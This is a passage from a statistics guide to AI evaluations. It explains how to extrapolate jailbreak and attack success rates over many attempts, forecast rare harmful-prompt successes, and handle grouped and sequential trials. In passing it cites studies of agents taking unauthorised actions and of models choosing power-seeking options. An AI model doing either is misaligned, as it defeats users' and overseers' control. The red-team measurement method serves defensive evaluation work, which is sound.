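| 5 | 39% | 39% | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 46% | 46% | 59% | 89% |
| 100 | 50% | 66% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 78% | 94% | almost 100% |

All four routes agree about a single attempt, but for 100 attempts they range from 50% to almost 100%.

Using each task's own rate treats the three unsolved tasks as impossible. But a model with a 5% success rate on a task would fail five times in a row 77% of the time, and would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. This route's predictions are too low on average because the chance of success within N attempts flattens out as p rises, so overestimating a task's rate raises the prediction less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Even for five attempts, the table shows that this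 route predicts 39%, although the model solved half of the tasks.

The pooled rate errs in the other direction, because it assumes that no task is harder than average. It is still the right choice when the threat is a user who would be satisfied with success at any task, rather than one with a particular goal. Feng and colleagues point out that if every attempt is at a new, randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average rate.

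The two beta-binomial fits differ because the moment fit implies that 37% of tasks have success rates below 1%, while the maximum likelihood fit implies 18%. Five attempts per task are too few to measure this share directly, since a model with a 1% success rate on a task fails all five 95% of the time. Both fits therefore infer the share from the overall shape of the results. The moment fit uses the variance, most of which comes from the task with four successes, so the model's performance on its easiest task largely determines that fit's prediction for the hardest ones.

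A worse result can therefore raise the predictions. If one of those four successful attempts had failed, the moment prediction for 100 attempts would rise from 66% to 86%, and the maximum likelihood prediction from 84% to 94%. The tasks would look more alike, so fewer of them would seem nearly impossible.

The choice of moment formula matters almost as much as the choice of method. The prediction is 73% with the analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ, and 78% if the evaluator divides by six instead of five when calculating the variance. As ρ rises through the wide range consistent with the data, with the mean refitted for each value, the prediction falls from almost 100% to about 52%.

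The two fits differ even more in the number of attempts the model would need to solve 95% of such tasks. The estimate is about 1,500 with the maximum likelihood fit and about 1.5 million with the moment fit.

Both fits also assume that the model would eventually solve every task, but some tasks may be impossible, for example because a filter blocks every answer. Feng and colleagues suggest an extended model in which a share π of the tasks has a success rate of exactly zero, so success levels off at 1 − π. If the three unsolved tasks are impossible for the model, the lowest prediction in the table, 50%, is correct, but no estimator can establish from five failures per task that they are impossible.

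### Regression and binned fits

An evaluator who has made at least N attempts at each task doesn't need to extrapolate. For each task, the evaluator can consider every possible set of N attempts from those made and calculate the share of sets that contain at least one success. This share is an unbiased estimate of the probability of succeeding within N attempts. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this estimator in 2021 to evaluate computer programs written by models. For the six tasks, it gives 30% for two attempts and 50% for five.

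To predict success beyond n attempts, researchers have often calculated these estimates for every N up to n and fitted a straight line to their logarithms against log N. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the tasks' success rates. They sorted the observed rates into bins, including one for rates too low to measure, and used maximum likelihood to find the distribution that best matched the number of tasks in each bin. On the real data, with all attempts included, the two methods gave similar power-law exponents. On simulated data with a known exponent, the binned fit had about a tenth of the straight-line fit's relative error when data were limited. The straight-line fit needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computing to reach the same accuracy.

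*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the previous paper, criticises both methods. The regression treats its points as separate observations, although they all come from the same attempts. For example, one success in five attempts gives estimates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% for one to five attempts, so a single success determines all five points. The points also differ in precision, and the power law may not yet hold at the small N where the evaluator has data. In the paper's tests, the regression often predicted success rates above 100%. The binned fit gave too much weight to low success rates, so its predictions for many attempts were consistently too low.

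Kazdan and colleagues replaced the bins with the beta-binomial likelihood of the success counts. They used programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts at each task, so they could compare predictions with actual outcomes. In their main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, roughly 80 per task, and the beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate.

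However, the methods did not have the same data. The new method spent more of its attempts on tasks the model had rarely solved, while its rivals divided theirs equally, so the real-data results don't show how much of the improvement came from the likelihood. A simulation with 64 tasks and 256 attempts does separate the two. For success within 1,000 attempts, the typical (root mean squared) errors were as follows:

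| How the attempts were divided | Beta-binomial likelihood | Binned fit |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.4 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
| More for tasks with few successes | 0.2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The likelihood fit is clearly better than the binned fit here, regardless of how the attempts are divided. But the simulation is an easy test for it, because the true rates were uniform between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, as the fit assumes. With such rates, the model also solves about 99.9% of tasks within 1,000 attempts, so always predicting 100% would have done about as well as the beta-binomial fit.

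### A test with 159 tasks

Feng and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on real data. Their method, SABER, also fits the beta-binomial model by maximum likelihood. For each combination of three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 tasks. They then drew 100 of these attempts per task to predict success within 1,000 attempts.

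The version of SABER that usually did best doesn't use β. It starts from the observed share of tasks with a success within n attempts and uses only α to extrapolate:

predicted success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − observed share) × (n/N)^α.

SABER's mean absolute error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for predictions from each task's own observed rate. (The paper's introduction reports 1.25 for SABER, but the twelve errors in its main table average 1.66.) The predictions from observed rates were too low in eleven cases, the same bias as in the six-task example, and exact in the twelfth, where the true figure was 100%.

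SABER itself also tends to underestimate the success rate, which is the less safe direction of error. It did so in nine of the twelve cases, and at worst it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. A goodness-of-fit check cast doubt on the beta distribution in that case and two others. The error in those two was at most 2.3 percentage points, so the method can tolerate some mismatch with the beta distribution.

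With fewer tasks, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.1 with 80 tasks and 2.9 with 40. Feng and colleagues also held the total number of attempts roughly constant and divided them over different numbers of tasks:

| Tasks | Average error with about 8,000 attempts in total | Average error with about 800 attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.27 points | 3.46 points |
| 80 | 2.19 points | 2.98 points |
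| 159 | 2.15 points | 3.42 points |

(The paper labels these budgets as 80,000 and 8,000, but the numbers of tasks and attempts multiply to a tenth of that.)

An average error of about 3 points from 800 attempts is impressive, but we can't infer from it how large the error would be with 30. In SABER's calculations, the variance of the estimated α is inversely proportional to the number of tasks. With only six tasks, the large-sample standard error of α is 0.45, larger than the estimate itself. SABER's formula then predicts 86% success within 100 attempts, with a 95% interval from −89% to 99%. A negative success rate is impossible, so the normal approximation is not valid here.

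When evaluators can choose how to divide attempts among tasks, about ten per task seems reasonable. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. Further attempts at a task help less than attempts at new tasks, because the estimate depends on how tasks differ.

SABER can also predict how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the tasks. With 200 attempts per task, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are useful, but the longest extrapolation is from 200 attempts to fewer than 500. The six-task example extrapolates by a much larger factor, from five attempts to 100.

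The choice of judge sometimes affected the result more than the estimator's error did. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate within 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, a model that never succeeds will appear to have a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. Evaluators who extrapolate to large N should check the apparent successes on the hardest tasks by hand, since a few errors there can change the estimate of α.

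### What the comparisons leave open

The results of Schaeffer, Kazdan, Feng and their colleagues support modelling the distribution of success rates when there are many tasks. Maximum likelihood did better than observed rates plugged into the formula, regressions on logarithms and binned fits, but none of the three papers includes a proper moment fit, so they don't show that it is better than the method of moments. A proper moment fit, like the one for the six tasks, accounts for the chance variation in each task's count before it estimates how much the true rates vary.

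Researchers could run this test with the existing data. They could repeatedly draw six of the 159 tasks that have 10,000 attempts each, sample five attempts per task, make both predictions, and compare them with the true success rate within 100 attempts. Until someone does this, the gap between 66% and 84% in the six-task example is best treated as uncertainty about the answer.

Under the usual conditions, maximum likelihood estimates in an exponential family model are approximately normally distributed in large samples, and their error shrinks like 1/√n. Kazdan and colleagues also give these properties as a theoretical reason for their method's success, but they wrongly add that the estimates are known to be unbiased.

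In an exponential family with two parameters, two totals calculated from the data contain all the information about those parameters. The beta distribution is such a family, but its totals require the tasks' true success rates, and the evaluator only sees counts. The beta-binomial distribution of the counts is not such a family when both parameters are unknown and each task has at least three attempts. To see this, compare the probabilities of k + 1 and k successes in n attempts. Their ratio is

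(n − k)/(k + 1) × (α + k)/(β + n − k − 1).

With five attempts, k runs from 0 to 4, and the logarithm of this ratio depends on α and β in a different way for each k. Two totals are therefore not enough to summarise the data, which is why the maximum likelihood equations for the six tasks required the number of tasks with at least one success, at least two, and so on. Statisticians call this kind of model a curved exponential family, because its two parameters trace out a curved surface within a larger family that has five parameters.

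The prediction can be biased even when the data follow a true exponential family, such as the binomial, and the observed success rate is an unbiased estimate of p. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at a task and makes five attempts. There is a 59% chance that all five fail, which makes the predicted chance of at least one success in 100 attempts zero. If any succeed, the prediction is almost 100%. The average prediction is therefore 41%, while the true chance is above 99.9%.

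The method's results on real data don't depend on this claim. Kazdan and colleagues also prove that their predictions converge as the number of attempts at a fixed set of tasks grows, but they acknowledge that the limit can differ from the true success rate if the beta distribution describes the tasks poorly.

### Extrapolating from the highest success rates

A developer may want to know what will happen when users send a model a huge number of different prompts. The danger then comes from the few prompts that work best, so the high end of the distribution of success rates matters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts the success rates of these prompts with extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample.

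Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the success rate p of each prompt in a test set, for example 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a success rate.

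The straight line comes from a result about maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel form, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

For example, suppose that 1 in 100 prompts has a success rate of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has a rate of at least 1%. The value of −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5, when prompts become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, 1 in 10,000 prompts has a success rate of at least 4.6%, and 1 in 100,000 has a rate of at least 13%.

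The rival method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, using their mean and standard deviation. (Jones and colleagues call it log-normal, because the logarithm of −log p is then normal.) They tested both methods on four Claude models with prompts that asked for 19 kinds of dangerous information. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest success rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also predicted how common prompts above a chosen success rate would be, and the chance of at least one success if users send each prompt once. Their errors are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means that the prediction was off by a factor of ten:

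| Quantity | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen success rate | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one success (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method was better each time, but its average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. The method's estimate was within a factor of ten of the true highest rate in 72% of cases. It also erred on the safer side more often, underestimating that rate in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

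The advantage was smaller in some tests of how often system prompts led a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. For the highest probability on a single question, the two methods had average absolute errors of 5 and 12 percentage points. When Jones and colleagues averaged over sets of ten questions, the methods did about equally well.

This comparison doesn't show whether maximum likelihood is better than the method of moments either, since both give essentially the same estimates for a normal distribution. It does show the danger of estimating the tail from ordinary cases. The log-normal method fits the bulk of the prompts and assumes that the same curve describes the extremes, much as the moment fit for the six tasks uses an easy task to predict the hardest ones. The extreme-value method avoids this by using only the top ten prompts. But ranked values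 from one sample are not independent, which weakens the method's regression. Kazdan and colleagues criticised the same weakness in a different setting. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set.

The method also needs more data than its ten points. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model without sampling. When they instead counted how often any useful answer appeared, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In cases where no prompt in the test set had a success rate above 50%, they then correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt in the larger set would exceed that rate.

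An evaluator with six tasks and five attempts at each can't use this approach. The three tasks without a success have no finite score, and the ten highest of about twenty results make up half the sample, which is too much to treat as its tail. With so few trials, the observed share of tasks solved within the attempts made is more reliable. If a decision requires a larger N, the evaluator can report the predictions of several statistical models and keep N as close as possible to the number of attempts per task.

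## Trials that come in groups

The intraclass correlation ρ affects how precisely an evaluator can estimate the average success rate, as well as predictions over many attempts. If a model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, thirty attempts at six tasks may give little more information about that rate than one attempt at each of a dozen tasks. The same problem arises when trials share a template, a tester or a working session.

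### Finding the independent unit

The evaluator can find the unit of independence by imagining a repeat of the study and listing what would change. If the claim is about cyber tasks in general, a repeat would use new tasks, so the task is the unit. If the claim is only about the six tasks in the test, a repeat would use the same six tasks with new attempts, so each attempt is a separate unit.

In the six-task example, with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 successes in five attempts each, the observed success rate is 20%. The standard error is about 6 percentage points if the rate is an estimate for those six tasks alone, and about 13 points if it is an estimate for all tasks of that kind. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that more attempts at the same tasks can make the first error as small as the evaluator likes, but can't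 remove the uncertainty about untried tasks. Claims about a capability threshold nearly always cover untried tasks as well.

The unit of analysis is often larger than a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how often 11 AI models took actions the user had not authorised, using 201 office tasks built from 47 templates. Tasks from one template share a trap, so the analysis treats the template as the unit. Unauthorised actions were 30 percentage points more common on ambiguous requests than on the other tasks, with a 95% interval of 10 to 53 points. If all 2,211 runs were independent, the interval would be about 9 points wide instead of 43.

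Trials can also be grouped by prompt or by person. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) drew up to 50 answers to each prompt but counted prompts rather than answers, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. In *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutoring, each participant tried each system several times, and the analysis grouped the trials by participant.

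When groups sit inside larger groups, such as attempts within tasks within templates, the evaluator should usually calculate the error at the highest level that a repeat of the study would change. This also accounts for correlations at lower levels. It doesn't work when groups cross. For example, if three testers all try the same ten tasks, two results can share a tester or a task, and the analysis has to account for both kinds of correlation. If every task comes from one template, the evaluator can't estimate from the data how much templates differ, and no correction can supply that information.

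### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the grouped ones. With n trials in every group, grouping multiplies the variance of the success rate by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so

effective sample size = total trials / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the six tasks, the method of moments gave ρ = 0.5, so the 30 trials count as 30/3 = 10. Maximum likelihood gave ρ = 0.32, and they count as 13. The evaluator can put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula and keep the success share at 20%:

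| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent trials) | 30 | 9.5% to 37.3% |
| 0.32 (maximum likelihood) | 13 | 6.6% to 47.0% |
| 0.5 (method of moments) | 10 | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| 0.78 (highest value compatible with the data) | 7 | 4.7% to 56.1% |

The choice between the two estimators matters less here than it did for predictions over 100 attempts. The uncertainty in ρ is a bigger problem, because six tasks barely determine it. Each interval treats its ρ as known, and with a limit of 5%, the first three intervals lie above the limit and the last does not.

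Repeating the same tasks soon adds little information, because the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ as n grows. With six tasks and ρ = 0.5, even a million attempts provide no more information than 12 independent trials.

The formula comes from a variance, so it can be inaccurate when successes are very rare. An evaluator needs 59 independent failures to rule out a success rate of 5%. With five attempts per task and ρ = 0.5, the formula multiplies this by 3, giving 177 attempts. A direct calculation with the beta-binomial model gives 26 tasks, or 130 attempts, which is still more than twice the number of independent trials.

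### What grouping does to the estimate itself

If all groups have the same size and that size doesn't depend on the results, grouping increases the error in the plain success share but doesn't bias it. The 20% in the six-task example is therefore an unbiased estimate for any value of ρ.

When groups differ in size, the evaluator has to choose whether to weight attempts or groups equally. Suppose one tester succeeds in 8 of 16 attempts and another fails in all 4. The pooled success rate is 8 in 20, or 40%, which describes a random attempt from this study. The average of the two testers' rates is 25%, which describes a random tester. If the threat is a randomly chosen novice, the average is closer to what the evaluator wants, because skilled testers may work faster and contribute more attempts, which would raise the pooled rate.

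The average of the group rates can be imprecise when some groups are tiny. A compromise is to weight each group by its effective sample size. With ρ = 0.5, the group of 16 attempts counts as 1.9 attempts and the group of 4 as 1.6, and the weighted rate is 27%. This weighting is safe only if group size is unrelated to skill or difficulty.

Grouping also shifts estimates from a fitted curve, even when the groups are equal. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 2% and the other half 50%. The average rate is 26%. But a logistic model averages the log-odds, and a task halfway between the two on that scale has a success rate of 12.5%. Both numbers are correct, the first as the average over tasks and the second as the rate for a typical task, so a report that doesn't specify which it gives could be wrong by a factor of two. Extrapolating to many attempts widens such gaps, as the six-task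 predictions showed.

### Clustered standard errors

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the usual starting point for grouped AI evaluations, recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require an estimate of ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall success rate from each result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and adds up the differences within each group. The variance of the success rate is the sum of the squared group totals, divided by the square of the number of trials. If results within a group tend to fall on the same side of the overall rate, the totals are further from zero and the standard error is larger.

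In the six-task example, the group totals are −1, −1, −1, 0, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 12, so the standard error is √(12/900), or 11.5 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for independent trials. The difference can be larger in practice. Miller found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones (cited in *evalci*, a software package for comparing models; Chandrahas, 2026). When they are, the trials carry less than a ninth as much information as the same number of independent trials.

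Clustered standard errors are reliable when there are many groups. With few groups they are too small on average, because they are calculated from the distances between the group rates and the overall rate, which is fitted to the same data and so lies closer to the group rates than the true rate does. With G groups of equal size, the average estimated variance is (G − 1)/G of the true one, or 83% for six groups. The estimate also varies a lot from study to study, and the normal multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this. If the group rates followed a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval from six groups would contain the true rate only about 87% of the time. The economist Colin Cameron and colleagues warned in 2008 that the standard tests can give too many false positives with between five and thirty groups.

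The simplest correction is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1) and replace 1.96 with the value from Student's t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.57 for six groups. For groups of unequal size, Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey (2002) proposed a more careful adjustment of the variance and degrees of freedom. Resampling whole groups, as Chandrahas's package does, doesn't solve the problem by itself. For the six tasks, it gives the uncorrected standard error of 11.5 points, and a third of the resamples leave out the one task with four successes.

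| Method for the six tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, ignoring tasks | 5.7% to 34.3% |
| Clustered, uncorrected | −2.6% to 42.6% |
| Clustered, with both corrections | −12.5% to 52.5% |
| Wilson with effective sample size 10 | 5.7% to 51.0% |

The corrected interval has a sensible upper end, but its lower end is impossible. Other results cause a worse failure by making the clustered standard error zero. This happens if the model succeeds exactly once at each task, because each task's deviations from the overall success rate then sum to zero, or if every attempt fails. With two attempts at each of six tasks, a true success rate of 20% and a true ρ of 1/3, the uncorrected interval contains the true rate in 87% of experiments and the corrected one in 88%. The corrections barely help because all twelve attempts fail in 11% of experiments, leaving a zero-width interval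 that the corrections can't widen.

### The clustered experiment

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to compare clustered standard errors with other methods. They kept the sample sizes and the uniform distribution of overall success rates, θ, from their experiment with independent trials. For each simulated data set, they drew a concentration d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, then drew each task's success rate from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). This is the beta-binomial model with ρ = 1/(d + 1), so the average ρ was about 0.6.

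The Bayesian method used the same model. It drew 10,000 pairs of θ and d from these distributions, weighted each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair, and took the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ as the interval. Only this method had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals had the wrong coverage because they ignore the groups. The clustered normal and bootstrap intervals account for the groups but still had the wrong coverage in small samples.

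The result is less decisive than it sounds. In the main experiment, the Bayesian prior again matched the distribution of the true values. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for θ, as well as fixed values of 50%, 80% and 95%, and the method still came close to its stated coverage. But they always drew d from the distribution that the method assumed, so the experiments don't show how well it works when tasks vary much more or less than that. They also left out the small-sample corrections for clustered standard errors. They write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data, though the t-correction would have been easy to include.

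For the six tasks, their model gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 51%, close to the Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 10. The model has the advantage of averaging over plausible values of ρ instead of relying on one. It also works when every attempt fails, although the interval then depends heavily on the priors.

Evaluators shouldn't assume that a package has solved these problems. Arawjo acknowledges that the evalstats paper doesn't report a validation of the package's intervals for repeated runs, and suggests a fully Bayesian version as future work.

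### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

The Bayesian method above is a simple hierarchical model, which treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a shared distribution. It can estimate each task's rate as well as the average.

With a beta distribution, the estimate for a task with k successes in n attempts is (α + k)/(α + β + n). It is a weighted average of the task's own success share and the overall mean, in which the task's own share has weight n/(n + α + β). Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the tasks' estimates towards one another. For the six tasks, the two earlier fits give these estimates:

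| Successes in five attempts | Task's own share | Method of moments (ρ = 0.5) | Maximum likelihood (ρ = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 62% |

For a task with no successes, a success rate of 3% or 6% is more believable than 0%. If we account for the whole range of plausible rates, the chance of solving such a task at least once in the next 100 attempts is about 45% with the moment fit and 70% with the maximum likelihood fit.

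Shrinkage reduces the average error over many tasks, but can increase the error for an unusual task. It assumes that, before the trials, the evaluator had no reason to expect the model to do better on one task than on another. If the model really is very good at the task with four successes, and that task is the closest to the real threat, pulling the estimate down from 80% to 62% understates the risk. The evaluator should then report that task separately. The figures in the table are also calculated as if α and β were known, so any intervals based on them would be too narrow.

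In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a framework for such models. It fits hierarchical Bayesian versions of models such as logistic regression, and its intended uses include evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. An evaluator can include several levels at once, such as tasks within domains, and compare models with different group structures. This helps when each tester attempts several tasks and each task is attempted by several testers. But with only two testers, the estimate of how much testers vary will come mostly from the prior, so the evaluator should check how much the answer changes under a different prior.

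### How much tasks differ in practice

Large agent evaluations offer some guidance on ρ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks, in twelve configurations. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If the tasks had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. A beta distribution that roughly matches the observed figures has a ρ of about 0.6. For a stronger agent with an average success rate of 63.5%, ρ is about 0.7.

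With ρ = 0.6, the 5,000 runs of one configuration provide about as much information about software tasks in general as 780 independent trials. Running each task ten times therefore costs ten times as much as running it once but provides only about 1.6 times as much of this information.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and that setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. For the first agent, the standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points, which is a fair error bar for one pass through these 500 tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the standard error of one pass rises to 2.1 points, because the choice of tasks adds variation.

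Milletarì and Kundu analysed an agent on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The standard errors they report for the original model imply a ρ of roughly 0.35 to 0.7, depending on the setting. They also simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they accounted for the grouping of runs by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 runs.

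None of these were dangerous-capability tasks, so the values may not apply to such tasks, but they are probably still a better basis for a prior on ρ than six tasks alone. For the six-task example, a ρ between 0.35 and 0.7 gives an effective sample size of 8 to 12.

### More tasks or more repeats

For the average success rate, an evaluator with a fixed number of trials should spread them over as many tasks as possible. With 30 trials, a true rate of 20% and ρ = 0.5, the standard errors are:

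| Tasks × attempts | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1 | 30 | 7.3 points |
| 15 × 2 | 20 | 8.9 points |
| 10 × 3 | 15 | 10.3 points |
| 6 × 5 | 10 | 12.6 points |
| 3 × 10 | 5.5 | 17.1 points |

Attempting each task only once also simplifies the analysis. If the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution whatever the value of ρ, so the evaluator can use the exact methods for a single rate. But the evaluator can't estimate from these data how much the tasks differ.

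A new task usually costs more than another attempt at an existing one, since an expert has to write and check it. If creating a task costs C times as much as one attempt, the best number of attempts per task for a fixed budget is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.5, this is three attempts per task when C is 9, and only ten when C is 100.

Whether to repeat tasks depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Predicting success within many attempts requires repeats, because the prediction depends on how tasks differ. Repeats also help measure how a change affects each task. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents get worse when the surrounding code is rewritten without changing what it does. It used only 54 tasks, but for each one it ran every agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The effect was concentrated in a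 few tasks, which a single attempt per task could not have revealed.

Using the same tasks in both conditions makes such comparisons much more precise, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. In one of the settings that Milletarì and Kundu analysed, extra training raised an agent's success rate from 53.4% (standard error 3.3 points) to 62.7% (standard error 3.5 points). The difference would have had a standard error of 4.8 points if the rates had come from separate sets of tasks, but because the tasks were shared, it was 1.1 points.

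Adding tasks can't make up for having too few groups of another kind, such as scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how reliably benchmarks rank AI models when the scaffold also affects the results. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most about 0.1, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are about rankings, not success rates, but the same reasoning applies to a red-team study that uses one scaffold. Such a study has only one group at that level, and an attacker may use a better scaffold.

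### When the person is the unit

In studies of how much a model helps people, the most important grouping is usually by person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One arm could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks that represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

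The trial assigned people to the arms, so the sample size is 153 people, however many tasks each person tried. If the correlation between one person's results were 0.3, five results from each of 77 people would count as about 175 independent results instead of 385.

The primary outcome was completion of the whole workflow, so each person contributed one result and no correction was necessary. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm (p = 0.76). Because so few people succeeded, the approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the internet arm's is wide, from 0.2 to 2.8. The primary result provides no evidence that the models helped, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

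Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a "typical" task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling makes use of tasks that many people completed, and the AI arm did better on four of the five. But a typical task is only part of the workflow, and five tasks are very few groups to generalise from. An evaluator could fairly cite the trial as either a failure to find meaningful assistance or weak evidence of a modest benefit. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about what later models can do.

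## Trials that depend on earlier trials

Trials can depend on each other because they share a task or a tester, and also because testers respond to earlier results. They stop after a success, drop approaches that fail and learn as they go. This can make an estimate imprecise and also bias it, sometimes by more than a factor of two.

### Stopping at a success

Suppose a tester repeats a task until the model succeeds, then reports successes divided by trials. If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate averages 26%.

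The tester reports a success rate of 1/N, where N is the number of trials. The first success comes on trial N with probability p(1 − p)^(N − 1), and the average of 1/N over these probabilities is −p × ln(p)/(1 − p). Most of this average comes from studies that succeed within three trials. The tester reports 100% in 10% of all studies, 50% in 9% and 33% in 8%, and these reports contribute 17 of the 26 percentage points. The relative error is larger when success is rarer. The average report is 16% for a model whose true rate is 5%, and nearly 5% for one whose true rate is 1%.

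Capping the number of trials barely helps. If the tester gives up after 20 failures and reports 0%, the average for a true rate of 10% is still 25%. Waiting for more successes helps more:

| Successes at which the tester stops | Average number of trials | Average report (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25.6% |
| 2 | 20 | 16.5% |
| 3 | 30 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 11.0% |

The last row also applies to ten testers who each stop at their first success, if they all face the same success rate and the evaluator divides their total successes by their total trials. Averaging their ten separate reports instead would give 26%.

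The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found an unbiased estimator for this kind of sampling in 1945. If the tester stops at the r-th success, on trial N, the estimate is (r − 1)/(N − 1). For example, if the third success comes on trial 20, the estimate is 2/19, or 10.5%, while dividing successes by trials gives 15%. The other two successes are equally likely to be any two of the first 19 trials, so 2/19 is also the probability that the first trial succeeded, given that the study ended on trial 20. If p is the chance of success on each trial, the average of these probabilities over all possible values of N, weighted by how likely each value is, must be p, so the estimator is unbiased.

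Haldane's estimator needs at least two successes. For a tester who stops at the first, the corresponding unbiased estimate is 100% if the first trial succeeds and 0% otherwise, which ignores every later trial. Even when the tester stops at the third success, Haldane's estimator has a standard error of 8 percentage points if the true rate is 10%, compared with 5.5 points for a fixed plan of 30 trials. An evaluator who wants a precise estimate should therefore fix the number of trials in advance where possible.

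### Intervals for any stopping time

The stopping rule also affects the interval. If a tester plans ten trials and sees one success, the exact 95% interval is 0.3% to 44.5%. If the tester instead plans to stop at the first success and it comes on trial ten, the upper end falls to 33.6%, because at high success rates, nine failures in a row are less likely than one or no successes in ten trials.

These intervals require the tester to choose a stopping rule in advance and follow it. Testers often decide whether to continue by looking at the results so far. Suppose a tester wants to show that a model's success rate is above 5% when it is exactly 5%. A single exact test at the 5% level after 28 trials would give a false alarm 4.9% of the time. If the tester instead runs the test after every trial from the second to the 28th and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is 9.1%.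 A tester who is willing to continue forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every trial, and the chance that any of these intervals ever misses the true rate is at most 5%. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. One construction compares each candidate success rate p with an average over all possible rates:

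1. Calculate the probability of the observed sequence at p, which is p^X × (1 − p)^(n − X) for X successes in n trials.
2. Average that probability over all rates between 0 and 1, with equal weight. The result is X!(n − X)!/(n + 1)!.
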